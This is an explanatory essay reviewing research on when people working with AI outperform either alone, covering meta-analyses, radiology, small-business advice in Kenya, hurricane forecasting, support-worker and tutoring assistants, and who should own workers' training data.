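When a worker disagrees with the stronger AI, the worker is wrong about eight times out of nine. Perfect judgment would also add only 3.5 percentage points to that AI's accuracy, compared with 14 for the weaker one.

In practice, a worker's errors are seldom independent of the AI's, because people and software often make mistakes on the same hard cases. If the worker also got wrong every case the AI got wrong, the two would disagree in only 10% of cases, and the AI would be right in all of those. The worker could then do no better than follow the AI every time. A worker is more useful alongside an AI if they make different mistakes, even if they make more of them.

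### Better than the worker, worse than the AI

Experiments mostly show the coin-tosser's result. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each had measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. The paper expressed every difference in standard deviations to combine studies that measured accuracy, errors or quality.

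On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would do better than about three-quarters of people without it. But human-AI pairs did 0.23 standard deviations worse, on average, than the better of the human or the AI working alone, so they did not show team complementarity.

The result that matters depends on the employer's options. A hospital that can't legally let software make a diagnosis alone needs to know whether the software helps its doctors. If a firm is free to automate, it needs to know whether a worker using AI does better than the AI alone. In these experiments, workers using AI usually did no better.

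The average combines two situations. When people were better than the AI, the pair outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
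|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The hotel figures fit the arithmetic above. If errors were independent, the participants needed to choose the right answer in 69% of their disagreements with the AI to beat it, and their combined score implies that they did so in about 60%.

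The results may also partly reflect people's reluctance to change their answers. Someone who follows the AI only when unsure will do well if their own answers are better than the AI's, and badly if they are worse. The human made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the review, so any such habit would have affected the results.

Comparing the human-AI pair with the better of the two working alone makes the pair look slightly worse than it is, because researchers identify the better one from the experiment's results, and the higher of two noisy averages tends to be too high. This bias probably isn't large enough to explain the losses where the AI was stronger, but it could account for part of the smaller overall figure.

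The type of task mattered too. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the pair did 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. When they created something, such as a text or an image, the pair did 0.19 standard deviations better, but that estimate rests on only 34 comparisons and the true effect could easily be zero. Pairs can also succeed at decisions. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* found that people with an LLM managed stock better than either did alone.

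#### Has generative AI changed the result?

Most of the AI systems in the 2024 review were older than today's chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review in October 2026 using only experiments on generative AI and found the same pattern. Almost none of these experiments had been in the first review.

| Difference, in standard deviations | 2024 review | 2026 review, generative AI only |
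|---|---|---|
| Pair compared with the human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pair compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The loss looks larger in 2026, but the margins of error overlap, so this doesn't show that pairs are getting worse. The second row also rests on much less evidence than the first. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the new review came from experiments that tested the AI alone, which is necessary to show whether people helped the AI. The other 91% can only show that AI helped people. Smaller experiments tended to report larger gains over the human alone, so the 0.53 may be too high.

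AI agents did nearly all the work of the 2026 review, from finding papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. A second agent, built on a different company's model, rechecked another 30 papers and found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. These checks are small, but the 2026 review agrees with the conventional 2024 review, which makes it less likely that the main result is an artifact.

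The review includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take months or years to appear, so it probably has few studies of the newest models. A stronger model should raise the first figure, because better advice helps people even when they use it badly. It could well make the second figure more negative, because a stronger model is harder to improve on.

Pairs did better on both measures when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is only an association, and the 2024 review found just three experiments that had assigned the parts in advance. Dividing the task could plausibly help, though, because the worker doesn't have to choose between two conflicting answers to the same question.

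### Counting the same evidence twice

The most detailed evidence on how professionals weigh advice comes from radiology. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with an AI's estimate of the probability of each disease, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and lab results.

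The AI was an image classifier from 2019, trained on about 224,000 X-rays, and it never saw the clinical history. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured each reading's accuracy by how closely it agreed with the average judgment of five experienced chest specialists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its estimates reduced the average distance between their estimates and the AI's by about 18%, but they took about 4% longer and on average became no more accurate. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%, so they had useful information that the AI lacked. An ideal combination of their readings with the AI's would have been more accurate than 86% of them.

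AI estimates improved decisions when they showed that a disease was very probably absent, and worsened them when they were in the uncertain middle range. The two effects roughly canceled out. The harm is more surprising than the benefit, because people who use extra information correctly could always ignore it, so it shouldn't make their decisions worse.

#### Two mistakes in weighing the AI's estimate

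To find out what the radiologists were doing wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how they revised their estimates. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that a disease is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log-odds with AI = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (log-odds from the radiologist's own reading).

Someone who combined the information perfectly would have *b* = *d* = 1 and would count the AI's information as evidence only where it added to their own reading. In the best-fitting version, *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its full weight and their own reading close to full weight. This is a partial form of unjustified rejection. By itself, this mistake would only have made the benefit smaller, because a person who moves too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the truth.

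The harm came from a second mistake. The radiologists treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. In a made-up example, 15% of patients have a disease. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance of disease at 50%, while the AI puts it at 30%. The radiologist has already taken the shadow into account, and should probably move down towards 30%. But 30% is twice the usual rate, so a radiologist who treats it as fresh evidence will move up instead. Giving that evidence full weight would raise the estimate to 71%. Giving it the weight these radiologists used would raise it to about 56%.

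The radiologists' actual readings followed this pattern. When the AI's estimate was between 20% and 60%, they reported higher probabilities than they did without it, although on average they should have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that double-counting moved the radiologists in the wrong direction in about 22% of readings.

#### Who should read which X-ray?

If radiologists weigh advice this badly, it may be better not to give it to them. Agarwal and colleagues worked out the best way to assign cases based on the AI's own estimates. The AI alone would read the cases where it is confident, and radiologists would read many of the uncertain ones. Even if a missed diagnosis is extremely harmful, radiologists would read only about 51% of cases, most of them without the AI's estimate. The researchers conclude that radiologists should work "next to as opposed to with AI."

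This is good advice for people who make these mistakes, but the mistakes may be correctable. Under the same analysis, a reader who combined the evidence correctly would handle many more cases with the AI than without it. The participants had seen only fifty examples of the AI's output beforehand, and years of use with feedback might teach them more. About 48% of them did improve with the AI, though neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who would. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 replication by Daniel Martin, in which radiologists with a more realistic sense of their own accuracy gained more. The arithmetic of disagreement would suggest this result, since radiologists who disagree with the AI benefit from knowing when they are likely to be the one who is wrong.

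The classifier gave the radiologists only a number. A modern LLM can explain the basis for its estimate, which might show a radiologist that it is relying on the same shadow they already saw. The evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review found that explanations made no significant difference, while the 2026 review found larger gains over the human alone when the AI explained its output. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their conclusion applies to generative AI.

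### Choosing among good and bad suggestions

The radiologists had one estimate to weigh at a time, whereas people who ask a chatbot how to run a business get many suggestions, some of which may be bad. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, tested this kind of advice on 640 small-business owners in Kenya, whose businesses ranged from poultry farms to internet cafés.

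In 2023 the researchers gave 322 of the owners free access to an AI advisor through WhatsApp. It ran on GPT-4, with instructions written for small Kenyan firms. A question about raising capital, for example, would lead to advice about family loans or a *chama*, an informal savings group, instead of venture capital. Each answer contained three to five suggestions, and the owner could type a number to hear more about one of them. The other 318 owners got printed-style business guides, which people in such studies rarely use. All the owners reported their revenue and profits in three surveys before the trial and four after it began.

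On average, the advisor had no detectable effect, but results depended heavily on how well the business had been doing before. According to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the AI made owners who had started in the bottom half do nearly 10% worse, while those in the top half "may have benefited by over 15%."

In an online appendix, Otis and colleagues correct their results for the number of tests they ran. After this correction, the loss among weaker businesses remains statistically significant (p = 0.02), as does the gap between weaker and stronger businesses. The gain among stronger businesses is less certain (p = 0.09). The best-supported finding about either group is therefore that the advice harmed the weaker businesses, which seemed to need it most.

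#### Why the weaker businesses lost

Owners of stronger and weaker businesses asked similar questions and received similar suggestions, nearly two dozen each on average. They were about equally likely to change something as a result, but they acted on different suggestions. Owners of weaker businesses were especially likely to follow generic ones, such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising, which can easily lose money if price was never the problem. Owners of stronger businesses found more specific ideas, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new car-wash detergent that customers wanted.

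The AI had only the information that owners typed in. Whether a price cut made sense depended on customers, rivals and costs that the owner could observe and the AI couldn't. The stronger owners seem to have used that knowledge to filter the advice, while the weaker ones seem to have lacked it or failed to apply it. David Holtz, one of the researchers, says in a Columbia Business School article, "You need expertise as a complement to AI access."

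This explanation is plausible but less certain than the result. It comes from an exploratory analysis of chat logs and survey answers that the researchers did after seeing who had gained. In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues had blamed the harder questions that weaker owners asked, but they later dropped that explanation. The trial didn't test whether teaching people to filter advice would have prevented the losses.

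The result seems to conflict with studies of narrower work, such as suggesting replies to support workers, where less skilled workers often gain the most. The quality of the suggestions may explain the difference. If nearly all of them are good, workers who follow them blindly will improve, and novices have the most room to do so. If good and bad suggestions are mixed, blind trust is risky and the ability to choose between them matters more. To judge whether an AI advisor will help beginners, an employer should therefore first check how often its advice is wrong and whether a beginner could tell.

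A WhatsApp advisor couldn't run a shop alone, so the trial couldn't test whether an owner and AI together do better than either alone. The trial also used GPT-4, which is several generations old. A newer model would probably offer fewer bad ideas and might ask more questions before suggesting a price cut, but it would still depend on the owner to describe the business accurately. Holtz says the service costs a few dollars per participant after development, and that there is some evidence that adding human coaches can help people use the advice better.

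### When the AI forecasts better than the experts

Hurricane forecasting is a current test of what experts add to a very good AI. The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in June 2025. Its specialists use them as guidance, along with older physics-based models, when they issue the official forecast of a storm's path and strength.

Google DeepMind's hurricane model is the best of the new AI models. Its three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that it predicted storms' paths better than the official forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to September 6, 2026, by as much as 30% five days ahead. It had also beaten the official forecasts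 at most time ranges in 2025. The two were about equally good at predicting storm strength.

For storm paths, the specialists and the AI together fail the test of team complementarity. The specialists had the AI's forecasts and much other information, yet their final forecasts were less accurate than the AI's alone. This is striking because these forecasters are among the best in the world and learn within days whether they were right. Reasonable caution may explain some of the gap. New weather models usually take years to refine, and in 2025 the center had no long record to justify following this one. The case for caution is weaker after a second season.

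#### Do the reasons for keeping a forecaster hold up?

The center gives several reasons for leaving the decision to people. Dan Brown, its operations chief, told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" their predictions from one run to the next, so specialists have to decide which models suit a given storm and blend them. Predictions do flip this way, but the need to blend models doesn't by itself mean that a person has to do it. The center's own program, HCCA, automatically combines the best models and corrects their biases, and by early September it had produced the best forecasts of storm strength that year.

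Consistency is a better reason. People have to decide whether to board up a house or leave town, and a forecast that swings every six hours is hard to act on. Forecasters therefore wait until a shift looks like a real trend before they change the official track. Lowry notes that the center knowingly gives up some accuracy for this, so comparing average errors penalizes the human forecasters for a deliberate choice.

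When Hurricane Lowell passed close to Hawaii in September, DeepMind's forecasts at first jumped around much more than the official ones, but their track errors were substantially smaller. The steadier official forecast may still have been more useful, depending on what people did with it, which track errors don't measure. Software could also smooth out the AI's jumps, so a fair test of the forecasters' contribution would compare their track with a smoothed version of DeepMind's.

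Brown also argues that an algorithm "doesn't look at live aircraft and satellite data" to work out a storm's current structure. Like a patient's clinical history, this is information that the human has and the AI lacks. If this information helps, it should help most with predicting a storm's strength, which is where human forecasters have done best relative to AI. In *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, Meszaros (2026) describes Hurricane Isaias, which struck Florida in October. Conventional models first predicted a path towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's correctly predicted the Florida Panhandle from the start. But the center's blended forecast was better on the storm's strength. This is weak evidence that the extra information helps, because it comes from one storm and software produced part of the blended forecast. Any advantage would also shrink if developers found a way to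 feed the same observations into the AI.

Another argument is that forecasting the storm is only part of the job. Michael Brennan, the center's director, told Meszaros that his staff translate the forecast into the hazards people need to pay attention to. The case for people is stronger here, because the track comparison doesn't cover this work. The AI could take over most of the track forecast while specialists explained what it meant for a particular stretch of coast. But DeepMind's model also predicts rainfall already, so this division of work may change.

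The forecasters Meszaros interviewed are also uneasy about relying on a "black box." Lowry says they don't know why the model gets a forecast right or wrong. This weakens the case for letting a person adjust individual forecasts, even though it is often given as a reason to keep a person in charge. A specialist who can't tell why the AI's predicted track has moved has little basis for deciding that it is wrong this time. With an AI this accurate, overruling it at random will usually make the forecast worse.

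People have a clearer advantage in deciding which models to use. In 2025, the European weather center's AI model predicted storm paths very well but predicted storm strength worse than a simple historical average. Its developers recognized that it vastly underestimated storm strength and introduced a correction in August 2026. The correction applied to the model's single forecast but not yet to the sets of alternative forecasts that professionals prefer, so Lowry warned against trusting those sets on strength for the rest of the season. Forecasters can find such a fault by comparing many past predictions with what happened, which is much easier than guessing whether the latest prediction is wrong when a storm is three days from land.

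## Can AI pass on the skills of the best workers?

AI can pass on at least some of what a company's best workers do, and the weakest workers benefit most. The Kenyan business owners who lost money had to pick the good ideas from a list that also had bad ones. Support workers have had better results from an AI trained on records of what worked for their colleagues. The best workers supply many of the examples but gain little from the AI, so they may have less reason to keep producing new ones.

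### How the system is built

Skilled workers often know more than they can explain. A good support worker can tell when a customer needs reassurance before a solution, but would struggle to write down a rule for it. Such tacit knowledge used to be hard to build into software because a programmer had to spell out every instruction. Machine learning finds patterns in examples instead, so it can reproduce a practice that nobody has put into words.

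*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied a live AI assistant for support workers at a Fortune 500 company that sells business software. An AI supplier took an early version of GPT, OpenAI's family of LLMs, and trained it further on a large set of the company's past customer chats. Each chat was labeled with whether the worker solved the problem, how long it took and whether the company rated that worker a top performer. With both good and bad examples, the model could learn how they differed. The best support workers, for instance, often ask more questions before diagnosing a problem, which takes longer at first but keeps them from solving the wrong one. The supplier then trained the model to favor replies that showed empathy, pointed to the right technical documents and avoided unprofessional language.

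As a worker chats with a customer, the system reads the conversation and suggests replies and links to documents. If a customer can't track employees' hours on business trips, the right reply depends on which version of the software the customer has. Premium users should have the feature, so something is broken, while standard users need to upgrade. The system can take into account a version the customer mentioned ten messages earlier. Only the worker sees the suggestions, and can send, edit or ignore them. When the system has too few similar chats to draw on, it shows nothing.

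A novice who sends a question suggested by the AI is following an expert's practice without knowing the reason for it. This makes the AI an advisor, and it is also a coach only if using it helps workers do better later when they work without it.

### The comparison behind the 15% gain

The study covers 3 million chats by 5,172 support workers. Most worked in the Philippines, answering US small-business owners' questions about payroll, taxes and account access. The chats lasted about 40 minutes. About 1,600 of the workers got the AI, mainly in the fall of 2020 and the winter of 2021.

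The workers got the AI at different times for practical reasons. Each worker first had to attend a three-hour online session, and only two of the supplier's employees ran the sessions. The budget limited the number of licenses. Managers also sent members of the same team to different sessions so that enough people were left to answer customers. The share of an average team that had the AI rose from about 5% in October 2020 to about 70% by January 2021.

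Support workers solved 2.0 problems an hour before they got the AI and 2.5 while using it. That rise overstates the AI's effect, because support workers improve with experience and the questions change with the tax season. Comparing them with workers who never got the AI, who solved 1.7 an hour, overstates it further, because the workers who got the AI were solving more problems even before they had it.

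Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore used a method called difference-in-differences. It takes the change in each worker's output after getting the AI and subtracts the change over the same months among workers who didn't have it. As an equation, it is

*yᵢₜ* = *αᵢ* + *δₜ* + *β* AI*ᵢₜ* + *γXᵢₜ* + *εᵢₜ*.

Here *yᵢₜ* is the number of problems that worker *i* solved per hour in month *t*. *αᵢ* captures how good that worker usually is, *δₜ* captures whatever affected everyone that month, and *Xᵢₜ* adjusts for time in the job. AI*ᵢₜ* is 1 if the worker had the AI that month and 0 otherwise, and *εᵢₜ* is whatever remains unexplained. The effect of the AI, *β*, came to 0.30 problems an hour, or 15% of the 1.97 that these workers averaged before. Without the adjustments for individual workers and their experience, the estimate would have been 24%. The method assumes that, without the AI, both groups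 would have changed by the same amount.

Most of the gain came from speed. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, and workers handled more of them at once. The share of problems solved rose by about one percentage point, which could be due to chance, and customer satisfaction didn't change. Customers became noticeably more polite, and their requests to speak to a manager fell by nearly a quarter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' 2023 working paper gave slightly lower figures, which people still quote widely: an average gain of 14%, and a gain of 34% for novices and less skilled workers.

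### Who gained, and from what

The researchers ranked workers by their speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction over the three months before they got the AI. With the AI, the least skilled fifth solved 36% more problems an hour, while the most skilled fifth solved no more than before. The most skilled workers became a little faster, but their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Similarly, workers in their first month solved about 0.7 more problems an hour, while those with more than a year in the job solved no more than before.

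This gap could look wider than it really was, because people who rank at the bottom after a bad quarter tend to recover, and those at the top tend to slip back, whatever software they use. Brynjolfsson and colleagues plotted the raw data and found output rising at every skill level, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The AI helped most with moderately rare problems, where it shortened chats by about 14%. The reduction was about 10% for the most common topics, payroll and account access, probably because even a new worker soon learns to reset a password. It was 11% for the rarest topics, perhaps because the AI had few examples to train on. The AI seems most useful where its training data includes many more cases than the worker has seen.

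#### Did expert practice spread?

The text of the chats suggests that AI did pass on some of the best workers' skills. The researchers scored the similarity of the best and worst workers' messages from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). The score was 0.55 without AI and 0.61 with it. That is a large rise, since a single worker's own messages scored only 0.67 from one month to the next. The weaker workers also changed their writing more than the best ones did.

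Workers' messages would also become more alike if they all copied from one source, however good or bad it was. The AI also improved workers' English, especially in the Philippines, and found documents for them. Either could have raised output without passing on expert skill. To separate these effects, the company would have needed a second system trained without its best workers' chats, which it didn't have. The 15% gain is therefore the effect of the whole product, and expert practice probably accounts for only part of it.

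### What workers could do when the suggestions stopped

New workers started at about 1.8 problems solved an hour, with or without AI. Those without it took eight to ten months to reach 2.5. Those who had it from the start reached that rate in two months and passed 3 after five months. A third group, who received AI in their fifth month, improved at the ordinary pace until then and faster afterward. This makes it less likely that managers had simply given the AI to fast learners.

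These curves still compare different people. Turnover in the industry is about 60% a year, so the figures for the tenth month describe only those who stayed. The researchers also avoid the term "learning curve", because a worker who pastes in good suggestions gets faster without learning anything.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used software outages to compare how long chats took when workers who were used to the AI had to work without it. In one outage, on September 10, 2020, an engineer's test crashed the system, and the share of chats without suggestions rose from the usual 30–40% to almost 100%. Other outages lasted from a few minutes to a few hours.

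When the system was running, chats became 10–15% shorter almost as soon as workers got access. During outages, when workers had no suggestions, those who had used the AI for only a month were hardly faster than before they got it, while those who had used it for three months were clearly faster. The analysis adjusts for time in the job, so ordinary experience shouldn't explain the trend. The improvement was large among workers who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but there was none among those who had mostly ignored them.

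This is good evidence that the AI taught some workers something, but it doesn't show how much. Taken literally, the estimates imply that chats were 15–25% shorter during outages, a bigger gain than when the AI was working. Experienced users are unlikely to have been better off without it, so the chats during outages were probably different in some way. The researchers could also measure only speed, because the company recorded solved problems by the month, not by the chat. Workers who followed suggestions closely had chosen to do so, and may already have been keener to learn.

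Workers could plausibly learn from the AI's suggestions. Their managers held weekly feedback sessions but could review only a few chats, and often just told them to be quicker. The AI gave workers a specific sentence to try, and they saw at once how the customer reacted.

#### How closely workers followed the suggestions

On average, workers used 38% of the AI's suggestions. The fifth who followed them least in their first month still solved about 10% more problems an hour, while the fifth who followed them most solved close to 25% more. Part of that difference may be because workers who take suggestions differ from those who don't. But workers who were skeptical at first followed more suggestions over time, which suggests that they found them useful. Workers with more than a year in the job started by following 30% of suggestions, compared with 37% for the newest workers, and caught up within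 five months.

The best workers also followed more suggestions over time, although the quality of their chats had declined. They may have sent adequate suggested replies instead of writing better ones themselves. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that the study doesn't show whether workers edited the suggestions or copied them unchanged. The decline could therefore come from over-reliance or from a failure to adapt the AI's text to what the worker already knew.

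### Testing the result with random assignment

The study has limits. It covers one company whose products changed slowly. Where products change quickly, an AI trained on old chats could spread outdated advice. The model studied is also several generations old, and managers decided who got the AI and when, rather than assigning it at random.

The researchers tried to address this last problem in two ways. First, they used an August 2020 pilot in which the company chose half of about 50 workers at random to use the AI. The records identified the 22 who got it but not the comparison group, so the researchers compared those 22 with everyone else and found similar gains. Second, they repeated the main analysis using the date when a worker's team first got access, which a manager's opinion of one person is less likely to affect. This raised the estimate from 0.30 to 0.55 problems an hour. Both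 checks support a positive effect, but the second leaves its size quite uncertain.

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, has since run a much larger randomized test. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,940 of its support workers, all with less than a year in the job. For four weeks in early 2024, about half of them had an AI that suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it.

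The average gains were small. Workers with access identified the problem 8% faster, but whole chats became only 1% shorter. Customer ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. Customers were just as likely as before to come back with the same problem within three days, so the AI made the service quicker and more pleasant without solving more problems. Workers used the AI in only about a fifth of chats. The estimated effects of using it are roughly four times as large, but that still makes chats only 4% shorter.

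The differences between the two jobs probably matter. Alibaba's chats lasted about eight minutes, compared with 40 in the other job, and dealt with refunds and deliveries under standard procedures. Workers there already had a searchable library of approved replies, and an AI has less expertise to pass on when the company has already written most of it down.

The pattern by skill was much the same, however. Workers with the lowest past ratings gained the most. Ratings fell among the top fifth, and more of their customers came back with the same problem. This result is more convincing than the earlier one because workers were randomly assigned. Top workers with the AI can be compared with top workers without it, and ratings in both groups should fall equally after a lucky month.

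Ni and colleagues also suggest that the decline may have happened because the AI disrupted a routine that already worked well. Alibaba's workers handle several chats at once. When top performers used the AI, they spent longer away from each chat and took longer to reply, and more customers contacted the company again within ten minutes. If this explanation is right, managers might do better to let their best workers turn the AI off.

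### Advising tutors during a lesson

Tutoring is a harder test because a good reply depends on what a particular child has misunderstood. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI that advises human tutors while they teach mathematics by text chat. The tutors worked for a company called FEV Tutor and taught children in a southern US school district, most of them from low-income families.

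Experienced teachers had talked through their thinking as they decided how to respond to students' mistakes, and the researchers turned this reasoning into instructions for GPT-4. They didn't train the AI on the tutors' own chats because many tutors answered mistakes with stock phrases such as "Please try again", or simply gave away the answer. In earlier work, using teachers' reasoning this way had produced better replies than training a model on example conversations or writing it a careful prompt. The method can capture only what experts can explain when asked, whereas recordings of their work can also capture habits they aren't aware of. But it works where the records contain few good examples.

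A tutor who is stuck presses a button. The AI then reads the last ten messages and offers three replies, each based on a different teaching strategy, such as giving a hint or setting a simpler question. The tutor can edit a reply, ask for a new one or pick another strategy.

FEV Tutor assigned the AI to tutors at random. The trial ran for about seven weeks in spring 2024 and covered 783 tutors, 1,013 students and 4,136 lessons. Most lessons ended with a short test that students took without the tutor's help. Students passed it in 66% of lessons with tutors who had the AI, compared with 62% for the other tutors. Tutors who had the AI used it in only 29% of their lessons, and the researchers estimate that it raised the pass rate in those lessons by 14 percentage points.

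| Tutors | Pass rate without AI | Pass rate with AI |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62% | 66% |
| Lowest-rated third | 56% | 65% |
| Least experienced third | 61% | 68% |

When the lowest-rated tutors had the AI, their students did about as well as students of the highest-rated tutors without it. The AI clearly helped weaker tutors, but the evidence that it helped them more than others is less strong than the table suggests. In an analysis that also accounts for experience, the lowest-rated third gained about 6 points more than the highest-rated third, with a margin of error of about 7 points. The result fits the studies of support workers but wouldn't be enough on its own to show that AI helps weaker workers more.

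With the AI, the tutors' messages moved toward what the experts had recommended. The odds that a message asked the student to explain their reasoning were about 10% higher, and the odds that it contained only generic praise were about 10% lower. Some tutors complained that the suggestions were "too smart" for the children and needed simplifying.

Students' end-of-year test scores didn't improve. Wang and colleagues hadn't expected a difference, since students moved between tutors with and without the AI, and most had very few lessons with it. Tutors rated their own effectiveness no higher afterwards. The trial didn't test whether using the AI made tutors better at teaching without it, so it isn't yet clear whether Tutor CoPilot coaches tutors as well as advising them. It costs about $20 per tutor a year, while conventional coaching programs for US teachers cost at least $4,800 per teacher.

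### Why would experts keep teaching the AI?

The company in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study used its best workers' chats to train an AI system that improved everyone else's work, but the best workers themselves became only a little faster. Typically, 20–40% of a support worker's pay came from bonuses for meeting targets, and managers said companies often raise the targets when too many people meet them. An expert could therefore help train a system that makes their own bonus harder to earn.

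The system might also run short of new material. If the best workers increasingly send the AI's suggestions, their chats will contain fewer solutions that the AI doesn't already have. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of this. Workers who joined later, and started on a newer version of the model, gained as much in their first month as those who joined earlier. But the rollout lasted only months, and the model had been trained on years of chats written without AI. The problem is more likely to appear when the product changes and nobody has yet worked out the answers.

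Experts might also deliberately withhold what they know. In *Labor as Capital*, a preliminary draft, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) showed 1,039 full-time US workers one of two short videos about AI in the workplace. Both described what AI can do, but only one explained that employers can train it on recordings of their staff. Workers who saw that version scored 35% higher on an index of unwillingness to share their knowledge, for example by documenting their work or recording a demonstration. These are stated intentions, and people may behave differently at work. When the researchers asked to use participants' survey answers to train an AI, most people in both groups agreed, and the explanation about employers reduced agreement by only about 3%.

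#### Who should own the data?

US employers generally own what their staff produce at work, and few workers have a say in how a company uses recordings of them. One exception is the contract the Screen Actors Guild won in 2023, which stops studios from training AI avatars on actors' recordings without consent. Danielle Li, who worked on *Generative AI at Work* and *Labor as Capital*, has called for workers to have "clearer rights over the data generated by their work and compensation for it", according to MIT News.

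The obvious remedy is to let each worker sell their own data, and 70% of the participants whom Cullen and colleagues asked favored it. Their economic model shows how this can backfire. Suppose two experts know the same things, and an AI trained on either one's chats would be worth $100,000 to the company. Training it on both adds nothing. If *V*(1, 2) is the AI's value with both experts' data and *V*(2) its value with only the second expert's, then the first expert can bargain over

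*V*(1, 2) − *V*(2) = $100,000 − $100,000 = 0.

The second expert is in the same position, so the company can pay both of them nothing. Each sale also leaves the other expert weaker in the next wage negotiation. If the two bargain together, the company would lose the whole $100,000 by refusing, and the experts would get half if they had as much bargaining power as the company.

Cullen and colleagues conclude that workers should own their data collectively. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for everyone who produces information that AI companies use. The argument is strongest when workers' knowledge overlaps, as it probably does among people answering the same payroll questions. An expert with unique knowledge can bargain well alone. The model leaves out disputes within the group, such as whether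 the best workers should get a larger share than those whose chats taught the AI little.

#### Paying for old knowledge and new solutions

A payment scheme has to measure what each person contributed. *ANML* (2026) proposes a training method that gives more weight to better sources of data, and contributors could be paid in proportion to the weight their data receives. This would reward experts for what they already know, but it would not address the pay they might lose later.

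*Incentivizing Knowledge Transfers* (2025) deals with that loss in a model of an expert who trains a novice. The expert becomes less valuable as the novice improves, so after each round of training, the employer pays the expert up front the value of all their future losses. If a lesson would cost the expert $100 a month for two years, the payment would be a little under $2,400, since money now is worth more than money later. The expert in this model has leverage because they can stop teaching, but a support worker whose employer already records every chat has much less.

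Workers need a different incentive to find new solutions. *Brave New Data* (2026) examines how a company should pay an expert who already has an opinion and could also investigate further. It separates payment for the opinion from payment for the investigation, and includes a bonus when the investigation produces evidence that the company can verify. A support company could try something similar by paying a bonus to workers who solve problems for which its AI had nothing to suggest, as long as the customer doesn't come back with the same problem. The company can already see which problems those are.

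A simpler approach is to make teaching the AI part of the job. One manager told Brynjolfsson and colleagues that some contact centers have their most skilled workers review the AI's suggestions and write better ones. This pays experts for their time and gives them a reason to disagree with the AI. But an hourly wage for reviewing doesn't compensate them if the improved system later reduces demand for their skills. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a system Alibaba was already testing in August 2024 that handled some chats itself while workers supervised.

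## Can AI train people as well as human trainers do?

On skills that software can measure, people who train with AI do about as well as people with a human instructor, and sometimes better. The best results so far have come from human trainers who use the AI's measurements. The support workers who improved with suggested replies learned as a by-product of getting help with live chats, but developers build training systems so that learners do better next time without the AI.

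### The training cycle

Most training follows a cycle in which the learner attempts a task, someone or something measures how it went, and the learner gets feedback and tries again. A salesperson might make a call, learn that they ignored the customer's worry about price, and address price sooner on the next call. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* attributes the value of surgical simulators to this cycle, which it calls deliberate practice, and not to simulation alone.

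Each step used to take another person's time, and AI reduces the time needed for several of them. Software can play an angry customer or a chess opponent as often as the learner likes. It can give feedback during the attempt or seconds afterwards, while the learner still remembers what they did. It can also review every performance, whereas the managers of support workers in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study had time to look at only a few chats. Simulators are especially useful for rare emergencies, because a surgeon can finish training without having seen some catastrophic complications often enough to respond reliably.

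Software can only give feedback on what it measures. If it counts how often a salesperson interrupts a customer but can't measure whether the customer trusts the salesperson, the salesperson will probably learn to interrupt less and may learn nothing about trust.

### Practice with and without feedback

Practice with an AI does little for learners who can't tell what they are doing wrong. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Pacheco and colleagues (2025) had 94 novice counselors practice with patients played by an LLM. A randomly chosen group also got AI feedback on their performance. Those with feedback got better at asking questions and at reflecting back what the patient had said. Those who only practiced improved at neither, and their empathy declined. Interviews suggest this happened because, without feedback, they kept offering solutions when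 they should have been listening.

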